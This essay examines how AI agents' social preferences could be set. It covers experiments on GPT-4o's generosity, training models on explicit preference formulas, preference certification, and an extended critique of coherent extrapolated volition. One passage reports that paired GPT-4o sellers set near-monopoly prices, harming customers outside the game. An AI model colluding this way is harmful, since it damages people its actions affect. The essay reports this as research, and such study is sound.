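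People rated the even split as the most appropriate choice for both a person and a model, but they judged the model more harshly for every gift from £0 to £7, including the even split. On a scale from −1 to 1, its ratings were 0.10 to 0.21 lower. Neighbouring answers on the scale were 0.67 apart, so the largest difference was about a third of a step. For gifts of £8 or more there was no clear difference. Nearly twice as many people thought giving away the entire £10 was the most appropriate choice for a model as for a person.

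So a typical traveller might keep most of the credit but still think an agent should share it. Ruth's agent would meet the public standard by giving the sleeping passenger $50, although people in the experiment by He and colleagues gave only about $27 of every $100.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged refusals in the ultimatum game. They found it about as appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to do so. They also found it more appropriate to refuse a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was clear only for offers above half. For unfairly low offers, it mattered little whether a model or a person had made the offer.

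### What people expect a model to do

He and colleagues paid participants for accurately predicting GPT-4o's average choice. On average, participants predicted that it would give 32 of 100 tokens, much closer to the 27 they themselves gave than to the 49 it gave. In a later experiment, a new group predicted other people's choices more accurately. They gave 20 tokens on average and predicted that people would give 24.

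People also expected the model to resemble them personally. For each extra token participants gave, they predicted about a third of a token more from GPT-4o. The fitted line implies that someone who gave nothing would expect about 22 tokens from the model, and someone who gave 50 would expect about 40. The most selfish users would therefore be the most surprised. Frequent users of AI were no more accurate than others.

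The gap grew when the recipient got two tokens for each one given up. GPT-4o gave away 64 of 100 tokens, while people predicted 33 and gave 29 themselves. If the airline doubled whatever went to the sleeping passenger, an agent that behaved like GPT-4o would leave Ruth with $36 and the stranger with $128. Together they would have $64 more than if the agent had kept everything for Ruth, but she might not have agreed to the split.

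He and colleagues show mathematically that people who make these mistakes hand too many decisions to AI. Making the AI somewhat more like its users can even hurt them. Suppose Ruth makes her own decisions because she can see that an agent would choose very differently. An improved agent might seem similar enough that she delegates to it, even though she would still make better choices for herself.

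### Choosing a formula openly

Lu and colleagues propose that developers decide which preferences they want an AI to have, write them as a formula and train the AI on choices that follow from that formula. Chen, Hansen and Lu argue in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that this would let citizens, courts and regulators debate the formula's weights, which they can't easily do when the weights emerge from thousands of ratings.

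Lu and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o. One had a purely selfish formula. The other followed a formula that economists call *homo moralis*, which gives some weight to asking what would happen if everyone did the same:

U = (1 − κ) · (own payoff given what others will probably do) + κ · (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

Suppose Anna and Ben each choose whether to cooperate. They get $8 each if both do and $4 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets $3 and the other gets $9. Anna thinks there is a 30% chance that Ben will cooperate. Cooperating would earn her $4.50 on average and refusing would earn her $5.50, so a selfish Anna refuses. But if Ben did whatever she did, cooperating would earn her $8 and refusing $4. With κ at 0.5, the score for each choice is the average of these two amounts. Cooperating scores 6.25 and refusing 4.75, so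 she cooperates.

The researchers created 400 prisoner's dilemma examples for each formula. Each contained the payoffs, the reasoning and the best choice under the formula. They mostly kept cases where other motives, such as altruism or dislike of inequality, would have led to a different choice. After training, they fitted the same model of preferences to each version's play in three games.

| Player | Envy | Guilt | κ |
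|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Original GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Trained to be selfish (target 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Trained as *homo moralis* (target 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The original model's guilt of 0.61 is well above the average person's 0.24. An agent that maximised a Fehr-Schmidt formula would split Ruth's $100 evenly with the model's figure and keep it all with the average person's. The estimate isn't precise, since Chen and colleagues give 0.67 for guilt and 0.18 for envy in their summary of the same project. They call such models "nice but naïve", partly because GPT-4o's choices barely changed when the payoffs did.

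The training moved the models in roughly the intended direction, but their behavior didn't match the formulas. The *homo moralis* version still showed substantial guilt. The selfish version always cooperated when it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting would have earned more given what it expected others to do. Both versions always proposed an even split in the ultimatum game.

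The *homo moralis* formula is also less kind than its name suggests. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to be the passenger who responds first or the one who is asleep. She would average $50 if everyone in her position gave away the same amount, whether large or small. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same therefore gives her no reason to share, and the selfish part of the formula makes her keep everything. With κ at 0.5, she gives only if each dollar she gives up brings the stranger more than $2. The formula counts only the player's own payoff, so it gives no weight to a hen or a villager downstream, whose place the player could never take.

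Lu and colleagues also had pairs of identical models set prices as competing sellers. When the instructions implicitly encouraged high prices, the original GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price, and the *homo moralis* version charged the least. Cooperation between the sellers harmed their customers, who were not players, so a model that is generous to other players can still harm people outside the game. The *homo moralis* version's low prices are good for customers but hard to explain by its formula, because a seller who asks what would happen if both sellers did the same should prefer the price that earns both the most.

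The *homo moralis* training also affected the model's behavior outside games. Chen and colleagues report that it raised the model's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules from 0.22 to 0.84. On questions that test for social bias and contain enough information to answer, the model's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.97. These improvements are encouraging, but the formula has no term for safety rules or bias, so people who read a published formula wouldn't learn everything the training had changed.

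Chen and colleagues want independent evaluators to measure a model's preferences in games and certify it before companies use it in markets or public services. Certification would work only if a model's play in those games predicted its behaviour elsewhere. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences from standard economic tests didn't consistently predict how models acted in three dilemmas over shared resources and risks. Estimates from one dilemma helped predict behaviour in the others, though, so evaluators might do better to use tests that closely resemble the work the model will do.

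Rewording a game can also change a model's choices. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) changed the descriptions of seven games but kept the payoffs the same. Patterns they learned from some descriptions often predicted the models' choices less well under others, though DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was more consistent. Chen and colleagues propose limiting each certificate to a particular model, system prompt and use, and requiring a new test whenever any of these changes.

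## Would reflection make the target kinder?

Copied choices, pooled ratings and fitted formulas are all based on what people want now. Coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known form of extrapolation, is based on what they would want after learning more and thinking longer. If reflection makes people kinder, an AI that followed those extrapolated preferences could treat strangers better than most people do today.

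### What the AI would have to predict

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Anyone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B. The paper proposes an AI that would extend this idea to everyone alive and to much harder questions. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

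Becoming more like the person one wishes to be can change motives as well as factual beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by his decision once the hatred faded, the AI shouldn't treat the killing as something he wants. Excluding such wishes could remove some malice from the target without anyone having to list forbidden motives, but only the malice of people who would rather not be malicious.

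Strong wishes can outweigh weak ones, so agreement doesn't mean a majority vote. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. It would leave people to decide for themselves where their predicted wishes diverge. In his later account on Arbital, Yudkowsky recommends against making this the goal of the first powerful AI. He thinks that AI should carry out a limited task instead.

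### The case for calling it fair

People who disagree about an answer can still agree on how to look for it. Yudkowsky imagines two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one halfway between, but both might accept an AI that worked out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, people with opposed moral views might accept an AI that worked out what everyone would want on reflection, as long as nobody yet knew the result.

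The proposal also allows for its makers having the wrong values. Ancient Greeks who built an AI around their own values might have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and today's values may look just as bad to later generations. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give terrorists who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them not to trust their present opinions and to include everyone, and he concludes that he should follow the same advice.

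He has a reply to those who think most people are too selfish for this. He argues that they must be comparing people with a better standard, and that this standard came from a human mind, so extrapolation should be able to find it. But this shows only that some people have the standard. They could be a small minority, and more thought might not lead the others to adopt it.

People may also not agree to give every living person equal weight. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that a rich person could ask for weight in proportion to current influence, and a parent of many children could ask for weight for future generations. The commenter adds that if the aim is to stop people fighting over the AI, the obvious method is to give each person enough influence to make fighting pointless. Powerful people would then get more than an equal share.

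### When most people stay selfish

In 2004 Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be kind after reflection. The other 80% wouldn't vote for their own suffering, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He later described a version he calls the "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90% of people would happily abuse artificial people as slaves.

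His first answer was an off switch. A "Last Judge" could approve or reject the predicted outcome but not change it. If the judge rejected it, the makers could try another starting point, such as an imaginary typical human with a push towards altruism. He would allow them about three attempts, because makers who kept trying until they liked the result would be choosing it themselves.

His later three-stage check replaces the judge with a prediction of what the project's contributors would accept on reflection, weighted by how much each contributed. They can reject a result only if they find it too horrible to allow, not merely because the fallback, which leaves out wishes that ignore other people's welfare, might be better.

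The first check works only if the contributors are kinder than everyone else. Suppose five contributors with equal votes decide by majority, and they are a random sample of a population in which 90% accept the abuse. The chance that at least three object is under 1%. Real contributors wouldn't be a random sample, and people who choose to build an AI for everybody may well be unusually kind. But the project's funders count as contributors too, and they may have no special concern for artificial minds.

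The fallback can also fail. Suppose that of 100 people, 10 object to the abuse, 30 care only about themselves, and 60 care about other humans but not about artificial people. Removing the 30 still leaves the objectors outnumbered 60 to 10. To remove the 60, the makers would have to decide in advance that artificial people are among the "others" whose welfare matters, but the proposal was supposed to leave such decisions to reflection. The filter also doesn't measure how much people care, so the moderately altruistic students in Zurich, who would pay only 15 cents to give a stranger a dollar, would presumably pass.

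Yudkowsky defends the fallback as poetic justice, since people who think power entitles them to ignore others can hardly complain when someone with power ignores them. That is a good answer to the 30 but a poor one to the 60, who would never treat another human that way.

Shutting down prevents this AI from doing harm, but it leaves the world as it was, perhaps with a less careful developer about to finish another AI. The procedure is therefore a reasonable defence against outcomes the contributors would find horrible, provided reflection makes them kind. Nobody can run the full extrapolation to check whether it does, but experimenters have tried small parts of it.

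### Knowing more

People sometimes avoid learning how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) studied this with a dictator game that had two options and two possible sets of payoffs.

| Dictator's choice | Payoffs if interests conflict | Payoffs if interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dictator $6, other person $1 | Dictator $6, other person $5 |
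| B | Dictator $5, other person $5 | Dictator $5, other person $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of dictators chose B, the fair option, over A when they knew that their interests conflicted with the other person's. In another version, the two sets of payoffs were equally likely, and dictators could click a button to see which applied. Looking was free, but 44% didn't look, and 86% of those chose A.

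The Fehr-Schmidt formula can't explain this. In the conflict case, A scores 6 − 5β and B scores 5, so an informed dictator prefers B if their guilt (β) is above 0.2. With average guilt of 0.29, looking first and then choosing the better option scores about 5.36 on average, while taking A without looking scores 5.13. So an agent that maximised the formula would always click the button. If Ruth's agent could check for free how a choice would affect the other passenger, it would do so more reliably than people do.

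The result has held up well. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and people made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. But *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found that the rate of avoidance ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. In one experiment, people avoided information much less often when they had to choose actively whether to see it, and even less often when they would see it unless they opted out.

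Whether these people would want an AI to act on the missing information depends on why they avoided it. If they wanted an excuse to be selfish, they might object. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this with 4,626 people by adding a version in which the dictator's payment went to a third person. Dictators then had no selfish choice to excuse, but many still didn't look. Exley and Kessler estimate that concern for one's image explains at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the usual game. Laziness, confusion and a dislike of making trade-offs between people may explain much of the rest.

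tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, followed the same 878 people through several such decisions. When their own money was at stake, 22.5% avoided the information, compared with 20.4% when they were dividing money between two charities. Only about a fifth of those who avoided it in the first case fitted the pattern of someone looking for an excuse. Even so, the chance to stay ignorant reduced generous choices by 12 points.

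This is good evidence for the first part of Yudkowsky's idealisation. Most people who don't look seem to have no strong wish to stay ignorant, and many would choose more kindly if they knew the facts. But kindness was cheap in this game, since each dollar given up brought the other person $4. Knowledge can also reduce giving, since some people in the public goods games contributed only because they misunderstood the rules, and would contribute less once they understood them.

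### Thinking longer

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) suggested that thinking makes people more selfish. In one experiment, groups of four played a public goods game. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among those who obeyed the time limits, the quick players contributed about 15 percentage points more. If people's first impulse is to cooperate and reflection weakens that impulse, an AI aimed at what they would want after a year of reflection might have a less generous target than one that copied their snap decisions.

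Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 new attempts to repeat that experiment. They again found a gap in cooperation among players who obeyed the time limits, but it disappeared when they included everyone. Many players in the quick group had taken too long, and those who answered in time may have differed from the rest in ways unrelated to time pressure. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a bias from excluding players, with no effect of time pressure on cooperation.

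Later results are mixed. In *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), researchers got more players to obey the time limits, and quick players contributed 7.4 points more, though the margin of error just included zero. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), people under extreme time pressure were more selfish than people who had to stop and think.

The explanation may lie in what people have time to look at. *The Games We Play* (2022) reports that hurried players concentrated on their own payoffs in the dictator game but paid more attention to the other person's in the ultimatum game, where they needed to know what that person would accept. Time pressure may therefore reveal more about what people check first than about whether they are instinctively generous or selfish. None of this gives a developer much reason to expect that longer thought, without new facts or arguments, would make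 people kinder or less kind.

### Hearing arguments

Reflection would also expose people to arguments they have never heard. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has tested whether such arguments change what people do. In early experiments with Christopher McVey, a story about a child in need increased donations to charity, but philosophical arguments did not. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest to find an argument that would increase donations. The winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, raised the average donation from about $2.60 to about $4 of a possible $10 bonus. But it was written to win a contest for moving readers, and it included a vivid appeal to imagine their own child going blind.

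In a longer test, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned university students to read and discuss material on either charitable giving or the ethics of eating meat. In the meat group, the share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the other group it stayed at 52%. The groups differed more in their opinions than in their purchases, with 43% of the meat group agreeing afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

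Extrapolation would help animals a little if the AI predicted what reflective people would buy, and more if it predicted what they would think right, because someone can decide that factory farming is wrong and still give in and buy a cheap burger. Yudkowsky's wording fits the second reading better, since he describes what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were.

Other arguments might have much larger effects. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection gave people certain values whether or not those values were correct. Some philosophers use them against selfishness, or against favouring humans over animals, but not against impartial concern for everyone. People who accepted those versions would become kinder. But others apply the same reasoning to all moral values, which would undermine compassion too. Whether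 hearing every argument makes people kinder depends on which arguments they find convincing, and no donation experiment has tested that.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Reflection might also make people more impartial. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Huang, Greene and Bazerman asked people what they would want in a dilemma if they didn't know which of those affected they would be. Across seven experiments with 6,261 people, those who answered this question first were more likely to choose the option that did the most good overall when they faced the ordinary version. In one experiment, they were more likely to direct a real donation to the more effective of two charities.

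Weidinger and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members started with unequal advantages. The assistant could either maximize the group's total or put the worst-off member first. People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning how it would affect them, even when changing it would have benefited them.

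The two results favour different rules. Suppose the airline doubles any credit that goes to the sleeping passenger. An agent that did the most good overall would leave that passenger with $200 and Ruth with nothing, while one that prioritised whoever was worse off would leave each with $66.67. Impartial people could support either rule, so an AI that acted only where their wishes agreed might only rule out keeping everything for Ruth.

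People also find it harder to be impartial once they have had something to gain. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Konow in which pairs of people did equal work but were paid at different rates, through no merit of their own. Those with the higher rate divided their pair's earnings and kept 59% on average. They then divided money between two strangers in the same position, with nothing at stake for themselves. After Konow set aside some inconsistent choices, 39% favoured the stranger with the higher rate. People who had never divided money for themselves split the strangers' money equally. The first group seems to have come to believe the excuse that had suited them, and an AI that extrapolated their sense of fairness might keep that belief.

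The veil of ignorance protects only those whose position people can imagine occupying, as with the Frankfurt students who might swap places. Someone could ask people to suppose that they might be a hen or an artificial mind, but would first have to decide that these should be included.

### Aiming for the middle

Yudkowsky is counting on most people wishing they were better. Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, doubts that they do. He argues that most people aim to be about as morally good as their peers, and that they adjust their conduct to match the people around them instead of trying to meet a fixed standard.

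One objection to the claim that people aim to be morally average is that it is close to a tautology, since average people behave averagely whatever they aim for. The claim has more content if "aim" means a real intention, but people tend to rate themselves as morally better than average. Anyone who believed that and only wanted to be average could relax their standards until they no longer felt superior.

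In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford, Schwitzgebel denies that it is a tautology to call such an aim morally mediocre, since a strict moralist would call it horrible and a lenient one would call it fine. He is right, but this defends only his moral judgement. His description of people has content because it makes a prediction. If people match their peers, they should change their behaviour when they learn that they were wrong about how their peers behave. Grossman and Hua report some support for this, since in several experiments people were less likely to avoid information after learning what others did or approved of. These studies don't show that most people are aiming for the middle, however.

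If Schwitzgebel is right, the result of extrapolation could depend on small errors in how people see each other. Suppose everyone gives strangers 28% of a sum and copies what they believe others give. If they see others correctly, they stay at 28% however long they reflect. If they underestimate others' giving by a tenth each round, giving falls below 10% after ten rounds. If everyone instead tries to give one percentage point more than the rest, giving reaches 38% in the same ten rounds. Better knowledge would correct the underestimate, but it wouldn't make people want to give more than others do.

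In *Against the “Value Alignment” of Future Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Ethical Systems, Schwitzgebel argues that a superintelligent AI should do what is ethically best when that conflicts with what a typical human would want. He admits that philosophers disagree about what is best, and that a compromise between their views could look much like an average of human values. He proposes letting AI systems develop their own values, as children do. But children have human emotions and a human upbringing, and the experiments on people don't show that an AI's reflection would lead it towards kindness.

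### From ten seconds to fifty years

Yudkowsky suggests imagining what someone would think after a year of considering a question, or after fifty more years of growing up. The time-pressure experiments changed people's thinking time by only seconds, and the students who discussed meat had only a reading and one class. Most experimenters also changed one thing at a time, but the AI would have to predict the effect of changing knowledge, thought, argument and company together.

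Professional ethicists think about morality for decades, which is closer to the right length of time. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed American professors. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with about 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of professors outside philosophy. On most other measures, the ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues. People who become ethicists may have had different opinions from the start, so the survey can't show how decades of moral thought affected them. But it suggests that even very long reflection can leave people's conduct largely unchanged.

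Yudkowsky points out that, over a longer period, people came to see slavery as a crime after treating it as normal, and he expects future generations to be horrified by something people accept today. This is evidence that moral views can become kinder. But laws, wealth and political struggle changed along with the arguments, so we can't tell from history how much the arguments would have achieved alone. If Henrich is right that people learn fairness to strangers partly from markets and large communities, then fifty simulated years in Harbour and fifty in Upriver might produce different people. The AI would have to simulate people growing up in a particular setting, and that setting would have to come from its makers or its own predictions.

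The makers also couldn't easily check the result. Yudkowsky warns that even a good future would contain something that shocks people today, as the present would shock someone from 1800. A Last Judge horrified by the prediction couldn't be sure whether the AI had made a mistake or had correctly predicted human progress.

Makers could use the shorter steps without attempting the longer ones. They could tell people whom a rule would affect, have them choose it before they knew their own position, and ask them again a year later. This would probably give Ruth's agent a more generous rule than copying what travellers do with the money in hand. It would do less for the artificial people in Yudkowsky's example, unless the people choosing the rule had to consider them.
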